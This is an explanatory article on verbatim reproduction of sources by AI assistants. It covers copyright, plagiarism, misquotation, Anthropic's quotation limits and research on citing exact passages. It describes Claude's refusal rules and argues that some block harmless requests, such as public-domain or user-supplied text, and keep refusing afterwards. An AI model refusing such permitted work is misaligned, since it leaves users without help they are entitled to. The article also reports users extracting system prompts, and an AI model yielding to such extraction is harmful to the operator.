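# How Much Third-Party Text an AI Assistant Should Reproduce Verbatim

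## What it means for an assistant to reproduce someone else's text

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer many questions by searching the web, reading the pages they find and writing a reply. These pages are sources, meaning documents written by someone other than the user or the AI company. An assistant can reproduce a source's text verbatim, restate it, or leave it out. Verbatim reproduction means repeating a run of the source's words exactly, with or without quotation marks. Publishers, AI companies, lawyers and researchers disagree about how much text an assistant should reproduce this way.

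The practice is growing quickly. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which requests for information rose from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages in one year. It also cites figures from Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, showing that page fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold on its network over 2025.

### From the question to the answer

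Retrieval means searching for sources and giving their text to the model so that it can answer from them. It happens while the assistant is answering, not during training.

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, includes an example in which a model looks up the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model writes a search query, and Anthropic's servers run the search and load the results into the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. The model then writes a sentence giving Shannon's date and place of birth, with a citation that contains the page's address, its title, and up to 150 characters of its text. A source's words can therefore reach the user through the model's sentence or the cited excerpt, though in this example the excerpt is verbatim and the sentence shares little of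 the page's wording.

The model rarely receives a page as a human visitor would see it. Chen and colleagues planted unguessable codes in test pages, asked assistants to quote them, and compared the answers with their own server logs. The services they tested this way, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, did not return text that a page supplies only through scripts. xAI's service used only the first half megabyte of a long page. All three companies also keep copies of fetched pages and reuse them to answer other customers' questions, so an answer can rest on a version half an hour to more than a day old. A reader who checks the page may therefore not find the quoted text, even if the assistant copied it exactly.

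In the last step, the model produces its answer a piece at a time, with the question and the source text both in its context, and it can repeat a sentence from the source as easily as write a new one. Training affects which it does, and so does the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model before the user's first message. Those instructions may include a limit on quotation.

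### Memorised text and pasted text

A model can also reproduce text that isn't in its prompt. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, in which the model's weights store text, from extraction, in which the model outputs the stored text. Cooper and colleagues had earlier extracted the entire first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B. But if a user types the book's opening sentence and tells a chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot's answer is not evidence of memorisation, because it is copying from the prompt. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, before inferring memorisation, because a shorter match may be due to chance or to words leaked by the prompt.

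An assistant copying from a fetched page is like a chatbot repeating a sentence on request, because the original is available and a company can compare the answer with it. When the assistant reproduces memorised text, there is no fetched page to compare the answer with.

A single answer can draw on both retrieved passages and memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested for this by changing a fact, typically a date, in retrieved passages and asking the same question again. A model that gave the changed fact had used the passages, while one that gave the original had answered from memory. Six small open models drew between 1.2% and 15.7% of their classifiable claims from memory. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of those remembered claims still carried a citation. The exact rates are uncertain. On one model, the share from memory rose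 from 4.6% to 16.3% as the researchers moved the false date further from the true one, and all six models are far smaller than the assistants most people use. Even so, a citation gives readers a source to check but does not prove that the model took the claim from it.

Text that a user pastes into the conversation enters the context window just as a fetched page does, but the user already has it. If someone pastes in a contract and asks for its third clause, repeating the clause gives them nothing new to read and deprives no website of a visit. The harder cases involve pages that the assistant fetched and the user may never open.

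### Quotation, paraphrase, summary and citation

A quotation is verbatim reproduction that the writer marks as such and attributes to its source. A paraphrase restates a passage in new words and new sentence structure; Roig, in *Avoiding plagiarism, self-plagiarism, and other questionable writing practices*, adds that it must keep the passage's exact meaning. A close paraphrase keeps the source's structure and much of its wording. A summary omits some of the source's content. A citation only identifies the source, and it can accompany any of these or appear on its own.

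Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, express some of these distinctions in logical form. They compare a sentence *u* in an answer with *Q*, the set of source passages cited for it. In a quoted answer, *u* contains the passages in *Q* word for word. In a paraphrased answer, *u* and *Q* are equivalent (*Q* ⇔ *u*), so the rewording neither loses nor adds information. In what they call an entailed answer, which is closest to a summary, *Q* implies *u* (*Q* ⇒ *u*), so the sentence adds nothing to its sources and may leave information out. An abstractive answer may also contain claims that no cited passage supports.

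These definitions concern meaning and don't specify how much of the original wording a paraphrase may keep, and writing guides differ on this. Roig cites a guide that defines a paraphrase as plagiarism if a reader comparing it with the source could tell that the writer must have had the source at hand. An edition of the American Psychological Association's manual describes paraphrase more loosely, as reordering a sentence and changing some of its words.

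The strict rule is hard to keep in technical prose. The US Office of Research Integrity gives an example from molecular biology in which "affinity" has no usable synonym and "methylation" has none at all. An earlier edition of its guide included a non-specialist's model paraphrase of that passage, which turned out to contain a subtle misreading. The office also considers it impractical to define plagiarism by a number of consecutive words, partly because stock phrases recur in unrelated articles.

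### One news paragraph and four answers

The following report, of exactly 100 words, is fictional.

> Harlow Bay's passenger ferry will make its last crossing on 3 March, after county councillors voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to end its subsidy. The boat, in the harbour since 1961, carried 212,000 passengers last year, barely half as many as in 2015. "We cannot keep paying for a boat that most residents never take," said council leader Maren Oakes. The crossing loses the county about £1.4 million a year. Islanders on Sker, who have no bridge, will get a bus over the northern causeway, which floods at every spring tide.

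Suppose a reader asks why the ferry is closing and what will replace it. The assistant could print the paragraph in full. It could also answer in its own words, with one quotation:

> The county is withdrawing the ferry's subsidy because the route has too few passengers and runs at a loss. The council's leader, Maren Oakes, said, "We cannot keep paying for a boat that most residents never take." A bus along the tidal causeway will replace the ferry.

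A close paraphrase would look like this:

> The Harlow Bay ferry will make its last crossing on 3 March, after councillors voted 7 to 4 to stop its funding. The ferry has run since 1961 and carried 212,000 passengers last year, about half as many as in 2015. It loses about £1.4 million a year. Council leader Maren Oakes said the county cannot keep paying for a boat that most people don't take. People on Sker, which has no bridge, will get a bus over the northern causeway, which is under water at every spring tide.

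And a bare statement of the facts:

> The council has cut the ferry's subsidy. Use has roughly halved since 2015, and the route loses £1.4 million a year. A bus will replace it, using a causeway that floods at spring tides.

In the table, a word counts as copied if it belongs to a run of five or more words that also appears in the report. This rule leaves out names and fragments such as "£1.4 million", and a different rule would give somewhat different numbers.

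| Answer | Total words | Copied words | Longest copied run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Own words with one quotation | 48 | 12 | 12 |
| Close paraphrase | 87 | 54 | 14 |
| Bare facts | 35 | 0 | under 5 |

The close paraphrase copies more than four times as many words as the answer with the quotation, but none of them would count under a rule that covered only text in quotation marks. Readers also can't tell which phrases are the reporter's. The bare answer copies nothing and still covers most of what the reader asked, though it leaves out the vote, the closing date and Oakes's remark.

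### Infringement, plagiarism and misquotation

BYU's *Plagiarism and Copyright Infringement* defines copyright infringement as using a protected work without the owner's permission or a legal exemption. Plagiarism is using someone's work without credit, as if it were one's own. Courts handle infringement, while schools, publishers and professional bodies handle plagiarism under their own codes, which also cover works whose copyright has expired. A third problem, misquotation, is putting words in quotation marks that the source does not contain.

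Plagiarism, misquotation and copyright infringement can each happen without the others. An assistant that prints the whole ferry report accurately, under the newspaper's name, has not plagiarised or misquoted it. It may still have infringed copyright, depending on whether it had permission or an exemption applies, such as fair use, a US rule that allows some unlicensed copying based on four factors. An assistant that copies a page from a Victorian travel book without credit has plagiarised but not infringed, because the book is no longer in copyright. Plagiarism without infringement is also possible with newer works. Copyright Clearance Center's *Plagiarism vs. Copyright Infringement* notes that a copier may be within fair use and still be a plagiarist.

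Misquoting someone does not require copying any of their words. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism* that the New York Times attributed a quotation to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, that was actually an AI-generated summary of his views. Editing with AI can also produce misquotations. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) describes finding that 26 quotations in his published book were faulty. He says AI had "fixed" some of them while he was using it to refine the language, and that smoothly worded errors survived five editorial rounds.

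How often assistants misquote a source depends a good deal on the model and the set-up. In a BBC study from early 2025, described by Nieman Lab, 13% of the quotations that assistants took from BBC articles were altered or absent from the article cited. In October 2025, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, again found that assistants routinely misrepresented the news. Newer models can do much better when the text is in their context and they are told to copy it exactly. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues had fourteen models answer 222 questions from clinical guidelines and checked every quotation against the guideline text. Apart from formatting differences and marked omissions, all of Claude Opus 5's quotations were accurate, compared with 69% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

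Fixing one of these wrongs can leave another in place or cause it. Crediting the newspaper under a full copy fixes the plagiarism but not the infringement. Rewording Oakes's remark reduces the copying, but keeping the quotation marks around the new wording misquotes her.

### Four positions on how much to copy

One position is that an assistant should copy no more than a small, fixed number of words and paraphrase the rest. Another is that it should quote more, so that readers can check each claim against the source's wording. Others would judge each use by its purpose and its effect on the source, without one limit for all cases. Still others would let the source's owner decide, who may permit long extracts or none.

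Some of the disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts. The law matters to every side, particularly whether courts treat a short quotation, a close paraphrase and a full copy differently. The reason publishers lose readers also matters. A limit on copied words protects a newspaper if people skip it because the assistant has repeated its sentences. But if they skip it because they already have their answer, the 35-word version of the ferry story may do as much damage as the full copy, and the limit protects very little.

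The positions also differ over accuracy. The more often paraphrase changes a source's meaning, the more a low limit on verbatim text harms readers. But an accurate quotation may not support the claim beside it. In the clinical test, Claude Opus 5 attached verbatim quotations to 98.0% of its claims, and an AI judge found that they fully supported only 37.1%. In most of the other cases, the quotation supported part of the claim.

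Leaving the decision to owners works only if AI companies learn what owners want and act on it. Website owners have long stated their wishes in robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may read. Chen and colleagues tested whether three AI companies' fetching software requested this file, and only Anthropic's did. OpenAI says the rules may not apply when a user's question triggers the fetch.

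## The case for a low fixed limit

Under a low fixed limit, an assistant may quote a few words of a source and must paraphrase anything else it uses. Anthropic has given Claude rules of this kind. It publishes some of them, while others are public only because users got Claude to recite them.

### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic publishes the core system prompt for Claude's website and mobile apps. On 1 September 2026 it released the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, then its most capable generally available model. The prompt appears in English on a page of the company's Korean documentation, *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026). It forbids Claude to reproduce lyrics, poems, and passages from articles or books, "in whole or in part". The ban covers a chorus, a song's last lines, a melody written out note by note, and lyrics that a user enters line by line and presents as original work.

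After refusing such a request, Claude also refuses any narrower or reworded version for the rest of the conversation, and offers to describe or analyze the work instead. Lyrics and poems that first appeared before 1929 are exempt. Claude relies on its own knowledge of a work's date rather than the user's word, and declines if it is unsure.

Read literally, this limit is close to zero. Claude could not quote even the council leader's 12-word remark from the ferry report in the previous section, unless a single sentence is too short to count as a passage.

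Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the 30 October and 9 November prompts for Opus 5, a model from the tier below Fable, and neither contains the paragraph. Anthropic instead tells Opus 5 to decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm", and reproducing a verse of a pop song would hardly meet that test. The Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 prompts that Anthropic had published by October 2025 have no copying rule either. The November prompt also lists two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, so the September paragraph is evidence of what Anthropic chose for Fable 5.1, but its newest models may not follow the same rule.

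The core prompt is only part of what the model receives, so a missing paragraph doesn't prove that Opus 5 copies freely. Anthropic lists an "ip_reminder" among the warnings it may add to a conversation when a classifier, a program that screens text, detects something. The name seems to refer to intellectual property, but the prompt doesn't describe the reminder's contents. Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, reports asking Fable 5.1 about a rule he couldn't find in its published prompt. According to the model's reply, separate blocks of instructions follow the core prompt, including some for web search and citation.

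Willison, a software developer who archives Anthropic's prompts, also compared the Fable 5.1 prompt with its predecessor and found that the copying paragraph was new. He doubts that the timing was a coincidence, because news had broken within days that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of song lyrics. He cites no statement from the company. The dates fit, and lyrics come first in the paragraph's list. But the suit, as he describes it, concerns training, while the paragraph governs what Claude writes. The suit is also against the whole company, yet the Opus 5 prompt, published two months later, has no such paragraph. Anthropic's unpublished instructions had also barred lyrics for more than a year.

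### What users have extracted

Outsiders know those unpublished instructions only through extraction, in which a user gets a model to recite its own prompt. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that Ásgeir Thor Johnson got Claude to output its full prompt in May 2025. The prompt was 16,739 words long, more than seven times the length of OpenAI's prompt for o4-mini in ChatGPT. holo.mg's *Leaked System Prompt Shows How Anthropic Guides Its LLM*, a short notice from 8 May 2025, mentions a ban on quoting lyrics and lengthy excerpts.

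Willison quoted at length the search instructions for the next generation, Claude 4. Claude could include at most one quotation per answer, shorter than 15 words, in quotation marks and with a citation. It could not reproduce lyrics, even approximately or in encoded form. Anthropic also barred "displacive summaries" of 30 words or more, apparently meaning summaries that a reader could use in place of the source. Claude could not piece a protected text together from several sources, and users could not override the rules. Anthropic's stated reasons were legal compliance and avoiding harm to copyright holders.

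By November, Anthropic had changed the allowance to one quotation per source and called quoting 15 or more words from any one source a "severe violation", according to *Claude 4.5 Opus System Prompt* (2025), an extracted copy. An answer drawing on 20 pages could then include up to 280 quoted words, where the earlier rule allowed 14. The same prompt also had a stricter instruction to reword even short phrases in any claim that Claude cited. A model that followed that instruction would never use the quotation it was allowed.

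The 15-word limit was still in place in 2026. *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* (Sankrityayan, 2026) describes a copy of the prompt that surfaced in June, which required Claude to keep quotations under 15 words for each source and never reproduce lyrics, poems or full paragraphs.

None of these copies is official, and a model can recite its instructions inaccurately. But the same figure appears in copies from three models over more than a year, and Willison and Sankrityayan relied on different collectors, so Claude probably didn't invent it. The rules also don't cover every product built on Claude. Anthropic notes that its published prompts don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build their own products. Those companies write their own instructions and may set a different limit or none.

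### A model cannot settle fair use

The case for a low limit begins with doubt that the model can judge fair use, which depends on facts such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. An assistant cannot tell from a request and a page whether the user will put the passage in a school essay or on a rival website, or whether the publisher sells licences for extracts. Users can also lie about their purpose. The Claude 4 instructions that Willison quoted reflect this doubt. If a user asked whether a quotation was fair use, Claude was to give a general definition and explain that it was not a lawyer and could not decide.

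A more capable model would reason better about the law but would still lack many of the relevant facts. A judge might also disagree with its conclusion, and the company would bear the cost. On this argument, the company should set the limit so low that few quotations within it could infringe, so that the model never has to decide whether a quotation is lawful.

But not every case is hard to judge. A teacher who asks for two lines of a modern poem to explain its metre is making an ordinary request, and editors who are not lawyers approve such quotations every day. Setting a fixed limit also requires a legal judgment, because a company that chooses 15 words instead of 5 or 50 is deciding which quotations are safe before it knows anything about the work, the reader or the use.

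The premise is therefore a good reason to be cautious with long extracts, where a mistake is serious and the missing facts matter. It is a weaker reason to treat two lines of a poem like the whole poem, as Anthropic does in the Fable 5.1 paragraph.

### Small excerpts add up

A reviewer who quotes 60 words too many from a novel does the novelist little harm, but an assistant repeats its habits in a very large number of answers. Suppose 100 people ask about a 1,400-word news article. If each answer quotes a different stretch of 14 words, the answers together reproduce the whole article without breaking a 15-word limit. The total copied is the number of answers times the number of words copied in each. The company can't easily control the number of answers, so it limits the words copied in each one.

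This argument relies on the total, which is a poor measure of harm. Each of the 100 people in the example has one sentence, and none of them can read the article without visiting the site. The publisher loses a reader when a single answer gives that person enough to skip the page, regardless of what other people received.

Even if the total did matter, a low limit would do little to hold it down. Cutting each excerpt from 60 words to 14 reduces *q* by a factor of about 4.3. Assistants' page fetches on Cloudflare's network grew more than 15-fold in 2025. If the number of answers grew as fast, the total would still have risen about three and a half times.

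A strict rule also does more harm at scale. If a limit leads an assistant to make a legal definition less precise or refuse a harmless request, the assistant will repeat the mistake wherever the same situation arises.

Accumulation is a problem when all the excerpts go to one person. Someone who wants a 300-word song could get it in 22 answers by asking for 14 words at a time, without ever exceeding the limit. The Fable 5.1 rule on repeated requests addresses this in a way that a per-answer limit does not, because a user who has been refused the whole song cannot then ask for the chorus and after that the last line. Anthropic similarly tells Claude to judge a request for a drawing by what the finished picture would "add up to". The equivalent for text would be a running count across the conversation, which is harder to keep than a limit on each quotation but would track the harm more closely.

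### An assistant can restate facts in new words

Copyright protects an author's wording, and anyone may repeat the facts. If an assistant can state every fact in its own words, the reader loses almost nothing under a low limit. The bare 35-word answer about the ferry partly supports this, and a 15-word limit would still have allowed it to include the story's most quotable line.

Paraphrasing works less well when the reader needs the exact wording. Someone who asks what a lease says about repairs needs the clause, because a rewording that turns "must" into "should" changes the answer. The same is true of a statute, a politician's promise or a poem under discussion. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 includes a similar case. When a parent asks about medicine for a child, Anthropic wants Claude to find the product's label, confirm it against an official copy and report accurately what it states.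 The prompt does not require a quotation, but few parents would want the dose loosely paraphrased.

Anthropic's *Claude 4.5 Opus System Prompt* includes a small example of what rewording loses. A search result calls a film "a delight and a revelation". The prompt marks quoting those five words as incorrect, though the quotation would be unlikely to lose the review's publisher any readers. The approved version says that the reviewer praised the film enthusiastically. That is true, but it would fit almost any good review, and it drops the suggestion that the film showed the reviewer something new.

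Commentary loses detail in the same way. Sankrityayan says his article paraphrases the Fable 5 prompt and quotes only fragments because a model bound by the prompt's rules would have to do the same. Its readers learn that Claude must stay under 15 words per source, but not whether that limit applies to each quotation or to all of them combined.

This premise has a deeper problem, which is that restated facts can also keep readers from opening the page. Anthropic seems to have recognized this when it barred displacive summaries of 30 words or more. But that rule limits the restatement of facts, and the argument for a quotation limit assumes that an assistant can restate facts freely. The 35-word ferry answer might well count as displacive, in which case it would break the rule. A company that wants to allow such answers has to accept that a quotation limit won't stop them from replacing a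 visit to the page. To prevent that, it would have to limit how much an answer tells the reader, which would hurt users much more than a quotation limit does.

### A number is easy to follow and check

Supporters of a fixed limit can fairly say that the alternatives are vague. Two careful people may disagree about whether an extract is reasonable, but they will agree on its word count. It is also easier to check a word limit with a program than to check whether a quotation served a good purpose. A company can compare each answer with the pages the assistant fetched and flag every run of 15 matching words, and a publisher can do the same with the answers it sees.

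But a word limit must specify which words count. The close paraphrase of the ferry report has 54 copied words, with a longest run of 14, so it would pass a limit of fewer than 15 consecutive words but fail a limit of fewer than 15 copied words in total. The November 2025 wording, 15 or more words from any single source, could mean either.

The word limits in Anthropic's instructions weren't always consistent either. In the Claude 4 text that Willison quoted, one passage prohibited reproducing chunks of 20 words or more, another set a maximum of 15 words, and a third required quotations to be shorter than 15 words. A quotation of exactly 15 words satisfies the first two rules and breaks the third. One line also barred reproducing any copyrighted material, even as a quotation, while the next line allowed one quotation. A single clear sentence would fix most of this, so the fault lies more in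 the drafting than in the use of limits.

A model may also follow a number too closely. Drew Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the search instructions in extracted copies of the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts. The older prompt suggested one search for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. In the newer one, Anthropic removed the numbers and told Claude to use only as many searches as it needed to answer well. Breunig suggests that Claude may have been taking the numbers too literally, though he allows that the newer model may simply have better judgment.

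His guess concerns searches, where doing too many or too few mainly wastes time or weakens an answer. A quotation limit is meant to be literal, but a model that treats 14 words as the space available may cut a sentence before its qualification. The ferry report's last sentence has 21 words. An assistant can fit both the replacement bus and the flooding into a 14-word quotation that starts at "will get a bus", but a quotation that starts at the beginning of the sentence ends before the word "causeway" and omits the tides.

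### Refusing text that needs no protection

A simple rule is easy to apply because it ignores most of the circumstances, so it will sometimes block copying that harms nobody. For example, Anthropic exempts lyrics and poems published before 1929. That cut-off matched US law in 2024, but copyright in published works of that age lasts 95 years, so by 2026 it had also expired on lyrics and poems published in 1929 and 1930. Because the exemption covers only lyrics and poems, the rule against reproducing passages from books, read literally, applies to a page of Dickens.

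Claude will also refuse some requests because it is unsure how old a text is. It will recognise a Keats ode, but it may not be able to date a poem from an 1890s parish magazine, and a user cannot settle the date by telling Claude that they have the magazine in hand. If Claude declines by mistake, the rule on repeated requests means it will keep declining for the rest of the conversation.

The rule on pasted songs is meant to catch someone who enters a famous song line by line and claims to have written it. It also applies to a songwriter who pastes in a first verse while writing it and wants help with the second. Anthropic explicitly allows work on images of a person's own artwork or logo. The paragraph on text has no such exception, even though a writer who pastes in their own unpublished lyric already has the words and gains no access to anyone else's.

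Anthropic could reply that wrongful refusals do less harm than wrongful reproductions, since a user who is refused an old poem can usually find it elsewhere in a minute, whereas a wrongful reproduction may end in court. That is a sound reason for a company to prefer refusals when it is unsure, but it protects the company by inconveniencing its users, and copyright owners gain nothing when Claude withholds a poem that nobody owns. Anthropic could keep a fixed limit and avoid many of these refusals by exempting text the user supplied, unless Claude recognises it as someone else's, and by calculating the public-domain date each year instead of writing it into the prompt.

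## The case for quoting more, so that readers can check

When an assistant can quote only a little, a reader who sees a surprising claim can either trust the paraphrase or look for the passage in the source. Supporters of longer quotation want the assistant to print the source's exact words next to the claim so that the reader can compare them.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) explained why the system they built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, quotes its sources. They argued that people can judge a claim faster from a specific quotation than from a link to a whole page, since the link leaves the checking to the user. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that even a genuine cited source can be hard to identify or inspect. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) train models to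 quote trusted sources word for word, hoping to make checking trivial.

### How much time a passage saves

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, built a system that selects short passages from its sources, sorts them into groups, and writes one sentence from each group. The selected passages serve as the citations. When the system wrote long answers to questions, each sentence cited about 48 tokens of text on average, compared with more than 2,100 for a system that cited whole documents. People took 35 seconds to check the first system's output and 59 seconds to check the second's. The two systems wrote different answers, though, so the shorter citations may not explain the whole difference in checking time.

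*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller time saving. Its 162 participants judged AI answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. People who had the full article took 45.8 seconds per answer, and people who had three relevant paragraphs took 33.0. Their accuracy was 85.7% and 83.1% respectively, which is not a statistically significant difference. Three paragraphs are much longer than a usual quotation, so a well-chosen sentence might have saved more time.

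Readers also seem more willing to look at a source when they don't have to leave the page. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which only 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and could open two evidence documents in the same window. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim. The researchers paid participants to evaluate the system, so ordinary users would probably open fewer.

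### What a program can confirm

A program can check whether a quotation appears in its source. It has to allow for differences in punctuation and for marked omissions, but it doesn't need to understand the text. A paraphrase can't be checked this way, because a person or another model must judge whether it keeps the source's meaning. Such a search would probably have caught the quotations that AI "fixed" in Rosenbaum's book. The company running the search has to keep the version of the page that the assistant read, since the live page may have changed.

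Matching a quotation to its source proves only that the words come from there. They may still not support the claim beside them, as Zhang and colleagues found with many of the accurate quotations in their clinical test.

### Text whose exact wording matters

For some questions, the reader needs the original words even if the assistant is reliable. Suppose a statute lets a tenant appeal within 14 days of receiving a notice. If the assistant says "within 14 days of the notice", a tenant whose letter arrived late may wrongly conclude that the deadline has passed. Similarly, an insurance contract may cover "sudden and accidental" water damage. If the assistant leaves out "sudden", a homeowner with a slow leak may expect a payment that the insurer can refuse.

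Omitting part of a drug label carries a more serious risk. A label might allow one tablet every four to six hours, with no more than four in 24 hours. Someone who reads only "one tablet every four hours" could take six in that period.

Quoting also helps with disputed statements, because people often argue about the precise words. A minister who says "I have no plans to raise this tax" has not ruled out raising it, but a summary can easily turn the remark into a promise. A reader who sees the sentence can judge how much the minister committed to.

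Even an exact quotation may not settle a legal question. A statute may define "tenant" in another section, and an insurance contract may list exclusions ten pages after the quoted clause. The assistant then has to quote those passages too, or at least tell the reader they exist.

### GopherCite, an early design

Menick and colleagues called their system GopherCite. It sent the user's question to Google Search and gave the resulting pages to Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher wrote an answer, the title of one page and a quotation from that page, with markers separating the parts. In the formula below, *c* stands for the pages, and the evidence is the quotation:

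P(answer, evidence | question, *c*) = P(answer | question, *c*) × P(evidence | answer, question, *c*)

The model wrote its answer first and then produced a quotation to go with it. The researchers acknowledge that the quotation may not have been the reason for the answer.

The model's quotations could be kept exact by restricting it, while it was quoting, to word sequences that appeared in the source. Without this restriction, it still copied perfectly about 75% of the time after its first round of training.

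That training began with examples Gopher wrote itself. The researchers prompted it to produce tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and paid raters selected about 5,000 good ones for the training set. Raters also compared answers in pairs, and the researchers used 33,242 of these pairs to train a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. They used its scores to train Gopher further by reinforcement learning, and also to choose the best of up to 64 candidate answers at runtime.

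Raters then judged whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and "supported", meaning the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. GopherCite met both criteria on 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation. Answers and paragraphs chosen by human annotators scored 83.5% on the factual questions.

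The score also depends heavily on which passage is quoted. The researchers replaced each supporting paragraph in the annotators' answers with the sentence from the same article whose vocabulary was most similar to that of the question and answer. The score fell to 51%, although a program would have confirmed that every sentence was copied exactly.

GopherCite could also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" when the reward model's score fell below a threshold. When the researchers set the threshold so that it attempted about 70% of the questions, its scores on those questions rose to about 90% for facts and 80% for explanations. Users get fewer answers this way but can rely more on the ones they get.

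Newer models copy text far more accurately, but choosing the right passage is still difficult. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that models reliably identified the relevant document but were much worse at finding the exact words that supported an answer.

### Returning the passage with each claim

Developers can now buy this kind of feature ready-made. Anthropic's *Citations* describes one that works with all active Claude models. The developer supplies a document, and Anthropic's software divides it into sentences. Claude writes its answer and marks which sentence or run of sentences supports each claim. The software turns each mark into the cited text and its location, given as a page number for a PDF or a character range for plain text. The developer can then display the passage beside the claim or show it on a click.

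Claude refers to a passage and the software supplies the text, so Claude has little opportunity to misquote it. Claude can still refer to the wrong sentence, and Anthropic warns developers that it doesn't guarantee a citation for every value they ask Claude to extract.

Anthropic's (2025) announcement of the feature included statements from two customers. Jake Heller of Thomson Reuters, which makes the legal assistant CoCounsel, said that lawyers could not trust or readily use such a tool unless it cited its work. The financial software company Endex reported that its rate of source hallucinations and formatting problems had fallen from 10% to zero. Both statements are endorsements in a product announcement, and Endex's figure counts formatting problems along with hallucinations. But they show demand for exact passages in work where mistakes are serious.

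The 150-character excerpts that Anthropic's web search tool returns can be too short to check an answer. In the company's example, the answer gives Claude Shannon's date and place of birth, but the excerpt ends before the place, so the reader can check only the date.

In a stricter design, the model adds no prose of its own. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a search system for research papers that returns only passages copied from them. This prevents invented sentences, but the system can still select poor passages. On a small test of 100 pairs of questions and text sections, the best extraction model scored 53.6 out of 100 for selecting the same words as human annotators. Readers must also work out for themselves how passages from several papers fit together, which is much of what people want an assistant for.

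### Longer answers

Quoting the ferry report's 21-word sentence about the replacement bus would lengthen the bare answer from the first section by more than half. An answer with ten claims and a quotation of that length for each would grow by about 210 words, which is a nuisance for someone who only wanted to know why the ferry was closing.

A company can avoid most of this by keeping quotations out of the main text, as Anthropic's feature allows. Readers then see a short answer and open only the passages they want to check, but fewer people will look. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 83% of participants opened all the evidence when the system gave only its verdict and a certainty score, compared with 55–57% when it also explained its reasoning. Hiding a quotation also doesn't help a publisher who objects to copying, since the company still delivers the words.

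### Quotations out of context

An accurate quotation can give a false impression. GopherCite produced the answer that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings" and cited a page that quoted the company's slogan. On a set of questions designed to prompt false answers, raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. The reward model could not have detected when the rest of a page contradicted a quotation, because it was given only the quotation.

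Showing a little more text can fix many problems of context. Slobodkin and colleagues examined 109 sentences whose cited passages did not fully support them. About 42% were partly supported, and the missing details were often in the same sentence of the source or an adjacent one. An assistant that quotes whole sentences and links to their place on the page would let readers find most of those details quickly.

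More text from one page won't help if the assistant has picked the wrong page. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that looks convincing until the reader learns that several others failed to replicate it. They suggest having a second AI system search for quotations against the claim. But a paraphrase of the same study would be just as misleading, and the reader would have less to examine. The objection is therefore a reason to quote with context and look for opposing sources, rather than to paraphrase.

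### Readers who stop checking

Readers who see quotation marks may also assume that someone has already done the checking. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani et al., 2025), researchers showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust. Quotations could have a larger effect because they look like stronger proof, though the experiment tested only citations.

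Studies in which people examine the evidence are more encouraging. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, 70% of the AI answers were correct. People who saw the three source paragraphs accepted 64.7% of the answers, so they were slightly too suspicious. People who got an AI-written explanation instead were too trusting. They accepted 86.5% and missed many more errors. However, the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, and a more neutral explanation might have misled people less.

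*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar benefit for chatbots that analyse data. Citations to the steps of the analysis made correct claims seem more accurate than they did with no explanation, and incorrect claims less accurate. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports 11 cases in which participants answered correctly after ChatGPT had answered incorrectly, and in 7 of those they had checked sources. Other participants checked sources but still relied too much on ChatGPT.

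The participants in these studies had to judge accuracy, but someone reading an answer on a phone may behave more like the people who trusted random citations. A quotation helps that reader only if the company has checked both that the words are real and that they support the claim. A simple text search can confirm only that the words are real.

### A sentence is usually enough

In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 claims from three fact-checking datasets and counted the fewest sentences needed to settle each one. The average was 1.3 in the simplest dataset and 2.8 in one whose claims require facts from several articles. One claim said that *Telos* was an album by a band formed in New York City. A sentence naming the band and another saying it formed in Indianapolis are enough to refute it, and a longer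 extract from either place would add nothing.

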